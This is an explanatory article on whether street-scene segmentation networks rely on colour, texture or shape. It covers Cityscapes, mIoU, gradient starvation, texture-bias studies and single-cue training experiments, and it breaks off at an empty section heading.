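# Colour and texture reliance in street-scene segmentation networks, and whether training can unlearn it

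## What does a segmentation network do, and what are colour, texture and shape cues?

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to one of a fixed set of classes. In driving, the image comes from a camera behind the windscreen, and the classes include road, car, pedestrian and sky. Neural networks do this well on images that resemble their training data. Many do much worse when the light, weather or season changes, even though the street still holds the same kinds of object in much the same places. One suspected reason is that the networks depend on colours and surface patterns, which those changes alter. Several research groups have tried to remove this dependence through training.

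A segmentation network takes an image and outputs a second one of the same size, in which each pixel holds a class instead of a colour. In a street scene with a cyclist waiting at a crossing, the cyclist's pixels should be labelled "rider", her bicycle's "bicycle" and a nearby tree's "vegetation". Two parked cars that overlap in the picture merge into one "car" region, because the task does not involve telling individual objects apart. Some of the correct labels are purely conventional, and a network has to learn them from examples. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) sets out the labelling rules for the field's standard dataset. Under these rules, a driver seen through a car window counts as "car", because a window is treated as part of the object around it.

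### From pixels to labels

The input image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional network slides small filters over this grid. A filter is a block of weights, often 3 by 3 positions. At each place, it multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. A high sum means that the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, which might be a blob of green, an edge between dark and light, or a fine stripe. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of scores for where its pattern occurs. Each layer has many filters, and the next layer's filters run over the resulting stack of maps and respond to combinations of these patterns.

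Between layers the network usually shrinks the maps. *SegNet* (Badrinarayanan, Kendall and Cipolla, 2015) uses the common method, max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 window and so halves the height and width. After a few rounds, each remaining position summarises a large area of the image, which is 106 by 106 pixels in a small four-stage version of the network. This half of the network, the encoder, gains context but loses the exact position of edges, which is needed to draw accurate outlines. A decoder then enlarges the maps to image size, and a last layer gives every pixel a probability for each class. The most probable class becomes the pixel's label.

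During training, the network labels a batch of images, and a loss function adds up a penalty for each pixel, which is larger the less probability the network gave to the correct class. An optimiser then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the total. Nobody specifies which patterns the filters should respond to, so if responding to greenness lowers the loss on the training images, training will produce filters that do so.

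DeepLabV3, one of the most widely used designs, avoids part of the shrinking. Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation*, point out that encoders borrowed from image classification typically reduce resolution by a factor of 32 in each direction. Too much of this is ruinous. On a benchmark of everyday photographs, one deep variant of their network scored 75.2% when its maps shrank by a factor of 8 and 20.3% when they shrank by 256. Their alternative is atrous convolution (from the French for "holes"), which spreads a filter's weights apart so that it covers more ground without any extra weights. In one dimension the output at position i is

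y[i] = Σₖ x[i + r·k] · w[k]

where x is the feature map, w holds the filter's weights, k runs over those weights and r is the rate, the spacing between them. A rate of 1 gives an ordinary filter. At a rate of 18, a 3 by 3 filter still has nine weights but spans 37 positions in each direction. If the map is a sixteenth of the image's height and width, neighbouring weights sit 288 image pixels apart.

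The network's multi-scale module, atrous spatial pyramid pooling (ASPP), applies filters with different spacings in parallel to the encoder's last map. One branch uses 1 by 1 filters, three use 3 by 3 filters with spacings, or rates, of 6, 12 and 18, and a fifth averages the entire map. The network stacks the five results, and further 1 by 1 filters mix them into class scores. The network can then use evidence at a suitable scale for both a thin pole and the side of a bus. Chen and colleagues added the whole-image branch because, as the spacing approaches the size of the map, a 3 by 3 filter's outer weights fall outside the map and only the centre weight has any effect.

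SegNet, by contrast, keeps the shrinking but stores the position of the largest value in each pooling window, so that its decoder can put values back where they came from. *SegFormer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a transformer of the same name, which cuts the image into small patches and uses self-attention, a weighted mixing of information between patches, to combine information from distant parts of the scene without wide filters.

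### Scoring the output

Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right label, is a bad guide to safety, although it is the obvious score. In an image of 1,000 pixels, 600 might be road, 380 building and 20 pedestrian. If a network labels 15 of the pedestrian pixels as building and every other pixel correctly, its accuracy is 98.5% even though it has missed most of the pedestrian.

Intersection over union (IoU) exposes the failure. For one class it is

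IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the pixels correctly given that class, FP the pixels wrongly given it, and FN the pixels of that class that the network missed. Here road scores 600/600, or 100%. Building scores 380/395, or 96.2%, because the 15 stray pixels count against it. Pedestrian scores 5/20, or 25%. The mean over the classes, mIoU, is 73.7%. Had the network missed the pedestrian altogether, accuracy would have slipped by only half a point more, to 98.0%, while mIoU would have dropped to 65.0%.

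Real networks show the same gap between pixel accuracy and mIoU, and it is sometimes large. Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024), in *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, trained a network on images that kept texture and colour but not the shapes of objects, and tested it on ordinary street scenes. It labelled 72.2% of the pixels correctly but reached an mIoU of only 20.1%, because it did tolerably on road, building and vegetation, which fill most of the frame, and badly on nearly everything else. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Badrinarayanan and colleagues stopped giving rare classes extra weight in the loss, the small version of SegNet's pixel accuracy on a road-scene test set rose from 82.7% to 84.0%, while its mIoU fell from 47.7% to 46.3%.

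(mIoU has a blind spot of its own. It pools pixels over the whole test set, so within the pedestrian class one person close to the camera outweighs many in the distance. Cordts and colleagues proposed a variant that weights pixels by the size of the object they belong to, but plain mIoU is still the usual headline figure.)

mIoU also depends on which classes are scored. Cordts and colleagues defined 30 classes, dropped the rare ones and kept 19 for evaluation. They also grouped the classes into eight broader categories, seven of which are scored. The eighth, "void", contains everything that does not count towards the score.

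| Category | Evaluated classes |
|---|---|
| flat | road, sidewalk |
| construction | building, wall, fence |
| object | pole, traffic sign, traffic light |
| nature | vegetation, terrain |
| sky | sky |
| human | person, rider |
| vehicle | car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle |

Studies that report 20 classes have usually counted void as an extra class. Scores are higher for categories than for classes because confusing two classes in the same category, such as a bus and a truck, doesn't count as an error at the category level. One early network that Cordts and colleagues tested scored 65.3% over the 19 classes and 85.7% over the categories with the same predictions.

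They also scored a baseline that ignores the image. For every test image, it predicts the most frequent training label at each pixel position, which is roughly road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. Its mIoU was 10.1% over the 19 classes and 26.3% over categories. When a network's class mIoU falls to around 10% on heavily altered images, it is therefore making almost no use of those images.

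Relative changes can also mislead when scores are low. If a change in training lifts mIoU from 8.5% to 13.7%, the gain is 5.2 points, but the relative change is 5.2 / 8.5, or 61%. The same 5.2-point gain from a score of 70% would be a relative change of about 7%. *Just Drive*, a 2021 study by Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei that tried to make street-scene networks unlearn colour, states its main results as relative changes, so its percentages mean little without the underlying scores.

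### Cityscapes and SYNTHIA

Most of the evidence on street scenes comes from Cityscapes, which Cordts and colleagues recorded from a car in 50 cities, mainly in Germany. It has 5,000 images with fine pixel labels, split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for a test set whose labels the organisers withhold. Each city belongs to only one set, so networks are never validated on streets they trained on. Labelling and checking took more than an hour and a half per image. When different annotators relabelled 30 of the images, the two versions agreed on 96% of pixels. As an example of good performance under these familiar conditions, Chen and colleagues report 77.2% mIoU for DeepLabV3 on the validation images, or 79.3% with finer maps and averaging over rescaled and mirrored copies of each image. The largest SegFormer reaches 84.0%.

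The Cityscapes team recorded in daylight in spring, summer and autumn, and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. A high validation score therefore shows only that a network performs well in fair weather during the day.

SYNTHIA fills some of that gap with computer graphics. Ros, Sellart and colleagues (2016), in *The SYNTHIA Dataset*, built a virtual city in the game engine Unity, where labels can be generated automatically because the software already stores which object each pixel belongs to. The city has four seasons, with snow in winter and flowers in spring, and the light ranges from sunny to cloudy to dusk. One part of the dataset has 13,400 frames from random viewpoints, with the lighting and the textures of road and pavement changing between shots. The other has videos of drives through the city, one sequence per season. A later subset, SYNTHIA-RAND-CITYSCAPES, has 9,400 images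 whose labels match 16 of the Cityscapes classes, according to the review *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation* (2020). SYNTHIA suits research on colour and texture because the same street can appear in summer and under snow, which allows controlled comparisons. However, Ros and colleagues warn that a network trained only on synthetic images usually does poorly on real ones.

### A tree in summer and in winter

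A cue is a kind of image information that a network can use to choose a label. For a tree in July, the colour cue is shades of green, the texture cue is the fine, irregular pattern of leaves and the small shadows between them, and the shape cue is a trunk with a rounded crown on top. By January, the colour is brown, grey or white, and the texture is a mesh of thin lines. The shape has changed least, because the trunk is the same and the crown, though ragged, keeps roughly its old outline.

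The labelling policy in Cityscapes' *dataset overview* treats a region where leaves mix with the sky behind them as entirely tree, and Cordts and colleagues define "sky" as open sky without branches. The correct label for the plain blue pixels between the bare twigs of a winter tree is therefore "vegetation". A rule based only on the colour of single pixels could not distinguish them from open sky of the same blue.

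Mütze and colleagues define colour as whatever a network can learn from one pixel at a time, and split it into brightness on one side and hue and saturation on the other. Shape is the outline of objects and their arrangement. Texture is the fine repeated pattern inside the outline. These cues are harder to separate than to define, because texture cannot exist without some variation in brightness or colour. Altering an image's colours may therefore alter its textures too. For example, if the leaves of a hedge differ in hue but not in brightness, converting the image to greyscale removes the pattern along with the green.

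The move from summer to winter is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of input images, P(x), changes between training and use, while the rule for labelling them, P(y | x), stays the same. Cityscapes contains a mild natural case. Cordts and colleagues trained a network on the 500 validation images and tested it on different subsets of the test set. City size and location changed the score by less than 1.5 points, but the network scored 3.8 points higher on images from the end of the year than on the test set as a whole. They suspected that the softer light of cloudy autumn days was responsible, and checked this by using outside temperature as a proxy for cloud. Scores rose by 4.5 points on cold days and fell by 0.9 on warm ones. Temperature is a crude proxy, and autumn streets differ from summer ones in more than their light, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.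 They also found that training on one kind of weather improved results on that kind but not on a balanced mixture.

The labelling rule stays fixed for whole images, but the relationship between a single cue and the label can change. In a summer training set, a brown or grey pixel is good evidence for road, wall or building, but in January it may just as well be a tree. A network that has learned the rule for the whole image still works when the season changes, while one that has learned the rule for colour does not, even though the two can score almost the same on summer images.

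## Why would a network trained on images lean on colour and texture?

Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between a rule that uses the whole image and one that uses only colour, because either can lower the loss. If greenness and a tree's outline both predict "vegetation" on the training images, the cue that lowers the loss fastest shapes the weights most. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls the result a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions.

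### Easy cues and starved ones

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of the cues a network could use: predictivity, which is how reliably a cue indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily the network can extract it. Colour is about as available as a cue can be, since a single pixel carries it. Fine texture spans a few neighbouring pixels, which the first layers already cover. To detect the outline of a bus, the network has to combine evidence from hundreds of pixels over many layers.

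A toy example shows how availability alone can decide the matter. Suppose a model has to tell vegetation (y = +1) from road (y = −1) using two numbers: a colour cue c = 3y and a shape cue s = y. Both cues are always right. The colour signal is simply three times as strong, which stands in for being easier to extract. The model adds the cues up with weights that start at zero:

score = w_c · c + w_s · s

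It gives the correct label the probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−y·score)), and the loss is −log p. Gradient descent then changes the weights at these rates:

dw_c/dt = 3(1 − p)  and  dw_s/dt = 1 − p

Colour's contribution to the score, 3w_c, therefore grows nine times as fast as shape's. Both rates are also proportional to the remaining error, 1 − p, which shrinks once either cue predicts the label well. If training stops when p reaches 99%, the score is 4.6, of which colour supplies 4.1 and shape 0.5. If the colour then disappears (c = 0), p falls to 61%, where 50% is chance. If the colour reverses, p falls to 2.5%. A model with only the shape cue, trained for exactly as long, would have reached 90%. The first model could therefore have learned to rely on shape, but colour reduced the error so quickly that the weight on shape stayed small.

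The name for this effect is gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) contains a proof for a two-cue case: if z₂* is the trained network's response to the weaker cue and s₁ the strength of the stronger one, then

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

so strengthening one cue weakens what the network learns about the other. The proof assumes two classes, cues whose learning is coupled, and a very wide network that behaves almost linearly in its weights. A small experiment in the same paper does without the last assumption. A network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two curved clouds of points, using both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points, the horizontal coordinate was just enough on its own, and the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser didn't bring it back.

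Real photographs can produce the same result. For *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), researchers brightened every training picture of a dog and darkened every training picture of a cat. Tests on unaltered pictures showed that the network had learned to classify by brightness alone.

(Starvation is harmless, or even useful, as long as the dominant cue keeps working, because it stops the network from fitting weaker and possibly accidental patterns. It does damage when conditions change.)

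The toy model is linear and its cues are perfect, so it omits the effects of nonlinearity and noise. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues found that, with noisy cues, linear models stay close to the statistically best mixture of the two. Adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units biased the model towards the more available cue, and extra depth increased the bias. When the gap in availability was large enough, networks relied on the more available cue even when it was less reliable.

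The argument so far supports a reliance on colour better than one on texture. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made artificial images that freely combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained networks on labels that two of these cues predicted equally well, then measured how accurately a linear classifier could read each cue from the upper layers. Colour could be read more accurately than shape, and shape more accurately than texture, even though a 10 by 10 pixel square was enough to tell the textures apart. The cues ranked in the same order before the networks were trained. A local cue is therefore not necessarily easy for a network to learn, and the case for texture needs evidence from photographs.

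### Most pixels belong to a few large classes

Segmentation adds a pressure of its own. The standard loss averages over pixels:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ

where N is the number of pixels and pᵢ the probability that the network gives to the correct class of pixel i. Every pixel counts the same, and the classes are of very unequal size. Chu, Kim and Han (2021), in *Learning Debiased and Disentangled Representations for Semantic Segmentation*, list the shares for the Cityscapes training images.

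| Class | Share of pixels |
|---|---|
| road | 36.9% |
| building | 22.8% |
| vegetation | 15.9% |
| car | 7.0% |
| sidewalk | 6.1% |
| sky | 4.0% |
| person | 1.2% |
| rider | 0.1% |
| motorcycle | 0.1% |

Road, building and vegetation make up three quarters of the pixels, and there are about thirty road pixels for each pedestrian pixel. Most road pixels are far from any outline and surrounded only by more asphalt, so colour, texture and position in the frame are the obvious evidence to use. Early in training, the easiest way to lower the average loss is to classify these surfaces correctly.

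Only about 7.5% of the pixels in Cityscapes lie near an outline, as calculated from the accuracies that Mütze and colleagues reported for borders, interiors and the whole image. They counted a pixel as a border pixel if another class lay within four pixels of it. Their network trained on texture and colour, but not object shapes, correctly labelled 75.1% of interior pixels and 37.2% of border pixels.

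However, a network trained on shape and colour, with the texture smoothed away, beat it in the interiors too, scoring 88.6%. Large areas favour cues that work in the middle of a surface, and in real street scenes those cues may well be colour more than texture. In images from a driving simulator, the texture network did better in the interiors, scoring 89.8% against the shape network's 82.6%. Mütze and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's small set of distinctive textures, whereas Cityscapes has rather little texture.

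A controlled test by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues supports the link between a feature's area and a network's reliance on it. Each image held a circle and a square, and the colour of each object predicted the label 90% of the time. A standard convolutional network relied more on whichever object was larger. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied more on the circle even if its colour predicted the label less reliably.

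This argument weakens as training proceeds. Once the network labels road confidently, road pixels have little error left, and the pixels it still gets wrong, many of them on small objects and borders, supply a growing share of the gradient. Class size therefore affects which cues a network learns first more than which it eventually learns. Even so, the survey *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023) describes a general bias towards majority classes under this loss. The usual remedy is to give rare classes more weight, but the gain can be small. In one of Chu and colleagues' networks, reweighting raised the mean IoU of the nine rarest classes from 57.0% to 58.1%, and overall mIoU by 0.1 points.

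### Cats with elephant skin

Most of the evidence about texture comes from image classification, where a network gives one label to a whole photograph. The standard dataset is ImageNet, with over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used images whose shape and texture disagree to challenge a view common until about 2018, that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet build up from edges to parts to whole shapes.

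They took 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 texture images, such as close-ups of elephant skin. Style transfer, a method that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, gave them 1,280 cue-conflict images, among them a cat with the skin of an elephant. Networks and human observers sorted these into the 16 categories. (The whole project, with its control experiments, involved 97 observers and 48,560 trials.) The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

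shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Humans scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that also serves as the encoder in many segmentation networks, scored 22.1%. Three other networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that classifying ImageNet photographs doesn't require shape. They pointed to BagNets, networks that process only small patches and therefore cannot relate distant parts of an object. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, against 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The same BagNet's top-five accuracy was 10.0% on this version. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%, so that architecture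 can evidently learn shape when it can't rely on texture.

Milder interventions than repainting can also make a network rely more on shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied augmentation, the random alteration of training images. Standard recipes crop each image at random, sometimes down to 8% of its area, which often cuts an object's outline but leaves its texture intact. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Colour distortion, blur and noise each raised it too, and combining them raised it further. When all three were used more heavily, with larger crops and longer training, shape bias reached 62.2%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, as one would expect if texture is a useful cue there.

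The training objective mattered less. SimCLR, a method that learns without labels by matching differently altered, or augmented, copies of the same image, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for a similar network trained on labels. But the label-trained network reached 40.4% when it was given SimCLR's augmentations, so most of the apparent benefit of SimCLR's objective came from the augmentations. Replacing convolution with self-attention made hardly any difference.

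### What a pretrained encoder brings along

These results bear on street scenes partly because segmentation networks seldom start from random weights. Developers usually train an encoder on ImageNet, replace its final classification layers with a decoder and continue training on street images. When that second stage begins, the encoder's filters are already tuned to the features that separated the ImageNet classes. If many of those features were textures, the segmentation network can detect texture from its first training step, and by the starvation argument a cue available that early has an advantage.

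The pretrained layers that a segmentation network inherits also carry information about shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tried to recover both the shape and the texture of cue-conflict images from the hidden layers of a frozen ResNet-50. Just before the final pooling, they recovered texture 80.9% of the time and shape 66.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Shape was harder to recover after that point, so part of the texture bias arises in layers that a segmentation network discards. *Shape or Texture* (2021) adds that an encoder may hold information about an object's outline without holding the right class for each pixel inside it, so training on the segmentation task still has to supply those classes.

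Geirhos and colleagues have some evidence that pretraining affects the finished network. An encoder pretrained on both ordinary and repainted ImageNet, then tuned on the ordinary version, raised a detector's score on everyday photographs from 70.7 to 75.1. This is an improvement in accuracy on normal images and doesn't directly measure reliance on texture. Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested for that reliance in *Trapped in texture bias?* by running 68 finished models, most of which outline individual objects, on photographs with repainted textures. Pretraining method, augmentation and training schedule had only a minor effect on how well the models performed on these photographs, while the overall design of the model had a larger one. Their task is closer to semantic segmentation than classification is, and their result counts against the idea that networks simply inherit texture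 bias from ImageNet.

### Preference or dependence?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the cue-conflict result itself. They have three complaints about the images and the procedure:

- The "texture" in a cue-conflict image also carries colour and pieces of outline, so a texture answer may not be due to texture.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. A convolutional network sums evidence across the image, so the texture class gets far more area than the shape class.
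- The human observers answered by clicking on icons, which were silhouettes. That may have nudged them towards shape.

A more basic objection is that a cue-conflict image measures which cue wins when two disagree, and a cue may win because it is conspicuous, even if the network could do without it. Burgert and colleagues argue that, to find out what a network depends on, researchers should remove one cue at a time from ordinary images and measure how much accuracy is left.

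They did this with 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories and 20 human participants. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. They used a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt the overall arrangement ("global shape") and a 6 by 6 grid to break up the parts of objects too ("local shape"). The table shows what share of its original accuracy each kept.

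| | Texture suppressed | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 89% | 87% | 24% | 99% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 92% | 93% | 64% | 98% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

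The basic ResNet50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters without local shape. That is hard to square with a network that merely tallies up textures. The pieces of a 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, larger than the patches a BagNet sees, and a tally of local patterns shouldn't care much where they sit. The same architecture with a modern training recipe, which includes stronger augmentation and longer training, kept 62%, so much of the weakness came from the recipe. (EfficientNet, another convolutional design, remained fragile, so the recipe isn't everything.)

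The experiment has weak points too, some of which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Shuffling creates hard edges between pieces that no natural photograph contains, and some modern augmentations also cut images into blocks, which may have helped the newer networks handle the shuffled images. Shuffling is also the harsher treatment. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape signal, whereas the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of the texture signal, so a larger drop in performance after shuffling doesn't prove that a network depends more on shape than on texture.

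Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described every image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and computed J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(clean)

so that 0 means the categories are as separable as before. They compared blur, to suppress texture, with a warping of the image, to suppress shape, at equal SDI. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blur, which puts texture back in front. I would not treat that as the last word, because blur also weakens edges, and Jiang and colleagues replaced the shuffling with warping as well as matching the damage. They themselves limit the conclusion to the alterations, models, data and measurements they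 used.

The cue-conflict score has proved less reliable. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%, though the first recognises almost nothing. The score also depends on which labels the network may choose from. Across many convolutional networks, cue-conflict images produced an average of 4% shape and 21% texture answers when all the ImageNet classes were allowed, and 20% and 30% when the choice was restricted. Those averages correspond to shape biases of 16% and 40% for the same networks and images.

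"Texture bias" is thus partly a product of the test and partly of the training recipe. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that convolutional networks with basic training are more fragile than people when either texture or local shape is disturbed, and that changes to the training images can reduce that fragility. Removing colour did the least harm in both suppression studies. Colour was a perfect guide to class in the toy example, but it is a poor one on ImageNet, since cars and cats come in many colours. Networks depend more on colour where it is a better guide to the class. Burgert and colleagues found that converting images to greyscale greatly reduced performance on most of their medical datasets, and in aerial photographs, where many classes are surfaces such as fields, networks depended heavily on texture and noticeably on colour.

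Street scenes contain both surfaces, such as road and vegetation, and objects, such as cars and riders, so these classification results don't settle what a driving network relies on. The shuffling test is also hard to apply to segmentation because, as Mütze and colleagues note, cutting up and rearranging an image disrupts the task itself. They devised another way to extract texture when they trained networks on single cues. Heinert (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, has since built a shape-bias measure that needs no style transfer and applied it to segmentation networks on Cityscapes.

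## Which cues do street-scene segmentation networks learn from and rely on?

A street-scene network may fail on images without texture because the images no longer hold enough information to tell the classes apart, or because the network never learned to use the information that remains. A different kind of training can help only in the second case. Researchers use two kinds of experiment to tell these cases apart. They train a new network on images that contain little besides one cue to find out how much a network can learn from that cue. They also test an ordinary trained network on images with a cue removed, and measure how far its score falls to find out how much it relies on that cue.

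### Networks trained on one cue at a time

Mütze and colleagues trained new networks on Cityscapes, with a separate version of the dataset for every cue except colour. For colour, they left the images unchanged and restricted the network to two or three layers of 1 by 1 filters, so that it had to label each pixel from its own colour values alone.

To test texture as a cue, the researchers used the label masks to cut out patches of each class and stitched the patches of one class into a mosaic the size of a full image. They then divided an empty image into Voronoi cells, irregular polygons around random points, and filled each cell with a piece of a randomly chosen class's mosaic. The network had to label the cells. Any class could fill any cell, so the outlines carried no information about the class.

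They made two versions for shape. In one, a pretrained edge detector called HED (holistically-nested edge detection) turned each photograph into something like a line drawing. In the other, edge-enhancing diffusion (EED), a filter described below, smoothed away the texture but kept the main edges and the colours between them.

They trained two architectures on each version, DeepLabV3 with a small 18-layer encoder and SegFormer-B1, a transformer of similar size. All networks started from random weights, because pretraining on ImageNet would have taught the encoder other cues. For the same reason, the only augmentations were cropping and mirroring. They repeated every run with several random seeds and tested the networks on the Cityscapes validation images. The table gives the average mIoU in per cent. In the two columns headed "ordinary", the test images were unaltered except for the removal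 of any colour channels missing from the training images.

| Training images | DeepLabV3, ordinary | DeepLabV3, test images altered like the training images | SegFormer-B1, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| single pixels, brightness | 6.4 | – | – |
| single pixels, full colour | 11.3 | – | – |
| edge maps (HED) | 13.4 | 55.8 | 11.3 |
| texture, grey | 17.9 | – | 29.0 |
| texture with colour | 20.1 | – | 31.9 |
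| smoothed (EED), grey | 27.9 | 45.0 | 39.0 |
| smoothed (EED) with colour | 42.2 | 48.5 | 50.5 |
| everything except brightness | 59.9 | – | 58.8 |
| greyscale | 64.2 | – | 64.5 |
| unaltered | 65.2 | – | 66.4 |

The colour of single pixels is worth very little by itself. The baseline from Cordts and colleagues that uses only a pixel's position reached 10.1%, so colour without position is about as useful as position without colour. (It isn't useless: Mütze and colleagues could make out where the cars were in some of the single-pixel predictions.)

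Shape with colour scored 42.2%, compared with 20.1% for texture with colour. The order was the same on PASCAL Context, a set of everyday photographs, where the scores were 31.3% and 17.8%. Even with shape and colour, DeepLabV3 scored 23 points lower than it did with the full image.

The greyscale result is the most relevant to unlearning. A network trained without hue or saturation scored one point lower than a network trained on the full images, and individual runs varied by about half a point. On PASCAL Context the gap was 0.1 points. So a street-scene network could in principle ignore hue and lose almost nothing under familiar conditions. But a network trained on colour images may still come to depend on hue.

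### An unfair test for some of the cues

Most of these networks were tested on photographs unlike anything in their training, which lowered some scores far more than others. The network trained on edge maps was affected most. It scored 13.4% on photographs but 55.8% on edge maps, the best result of any shape network. An edge map of a street therefore holds enough information for a network to score within ten points of what the full image allows. But this network couldn't find the edges in a photograph full of colour and shading.

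The mismatch also makes hue look more useful than it is. For the networks trained on smoothed images, adding hue and saturation raised mIoU by 14.4 points on ordinary test images but by only 3.5 points on smoothed ones. Hue seems to have helped mainly by letting the networks apply what they had learned from smoothed images to ordinary ones.

There is no such correction for the texture networks, because the polygon images pose a different labelling task. Their 20.1% is therefore a lower bound on what a network can learn from texture. A network trained only on polygons filled with a single material has not been trained on real streets, where a pole may be a few pixels wide and the road covers a third of the frame.

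### Borders and small objects need shape

Shape and texture cues are useful in different parts of the image, which averages over the whole image don't show. At borders between classes, the network trained on smoothed colour images labelled 56.5% of pixels correctly, compared with only 37.2% for the texture network. Mütze and colleagues also trained a small network to combine the two networks' outputs, weighting them separately for each pixel. It gave more weight to shape near borders and more to texture inside large regions.

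The pattern also holds across classes. On Cityscapes, the shape network could segment most of the 19 classes, while the texture network mainly handled the few that fill most of the frame. To examine object size directly, Mütze and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to measure how much of each road region and each person the networks covered. The texture network covered most of the large road regions and the shape network missed much of them, but segmenting small objects depended on shape. This difference is a concern for driving systems because pedestrians and cyclists are small objects with a lot of border.

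In CARLA the texture network reached 56.5% overall, compared with 61.5% for the shape network. Combining the two gave 78.1%, slightly more than the 75.7% average of a single network trained on unaltered images. Texture does well there because the simulator has few surfaces and they are distinctive. SYNTHIA's streets are also rendered by a game engine, so a network trained on them may rely more on texture than one trained on real streets, although this experiment didn't include SYNTHIA.

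### Do networks learn shape when they have a choice?

Each of these networks had to use whatever cue it was given. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Rarely Learn Shape for Semantic Segmentation*, Zhang and Mazurowski (2023) tested which cue a network uses when more than one is available. They trained a U-Net, an encoder-decoder network common in medical imaging, to mark a target polygon in synthetic images. In one training set, the target always had the same outline, but its texture varied at random. In another, it had the same outline and one of five textures found nowhere else in the image.

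The network that could use only shape reached an IoU of 99.3%, and 96.7% when the textures were replaced with ones it had never seen. Its IoU fell to 3.3% when the polygons were rotated or flipped. The network that could use either shape or texture reached 99.0% on ordinary images and 90.0% after rotation, but only 28.8% with new textures. Shape perfectly identified the target in both training sets, but the network made little use of it when texture was also available.

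Zhang and Mazurowski summarise such results in a shape bias index. They first compute the relative drop for each alteration,

d = 1 − IoU(altered) / IoU(ordinary)

and then, with the common denominator of their formula cancelled,

index = (e^d_rotated + e^d_shuffled) / e^d_texture

where "shuffled" means cutting the image into 16 squares and rearranging them. For the network with both cues, the drops are 0.09 for rotation, 0.35 for shuffling and 0.71 for new textures, so the index is (1.10 + 1.42) / 2.03, or 1.24. The network with only shape scored 4.49. The paper treats values above 1 as a sign that shape matters more, but the formula has two shape terms on top and one texture term below, so three equal drops give 2. By that standard 1.24 is clearly on the texture side.

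Given the same correction, the "rarely" in the paper's title is well supported for the polygons but much less so for real images. On three real datasets (breast MRI, photographs of fish and CT scans of lungs), U-Nets trained without augmentation scored 3.40, 2.29 and 2.65, all above 2. These scores don't show that the networks had learned shape, because the index depends on how harsh each alteration to appearance is, and the alterations in these datasets (added noise, a different scanner, a related species of fish) were much milder than those for the polygons.

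Zhang and Mazurowski also found that a network trained on shape alone kept an IoU above 0.9 under 100 combinations of foreground and background brightness, the kind of stability people hope to gain by reducing reliance on appearance. But such networks did steadily worse as the outlines became more distorted, and varying the shapes in training only made the decline less steep. Zhang and Mazurowski acknowledge that their assumption of similar shapes may fail in natural images. In a street, for example, outlines vary far more among pedestrians than among stop signs. Shape is therefore a less reliable guide there than it was for their polygons, and training is less likely to make a network rely on it.

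They also found that the network needs a large enough receptive field, the area of the image that can influence one position in its deepest layer. The index fell suddenly once the polygons became larger than this area. Spacing out the filter weights, as DeepLabV3 does, allowed the polygons to be larger before the index fell.

### How smoothing and shuffling work

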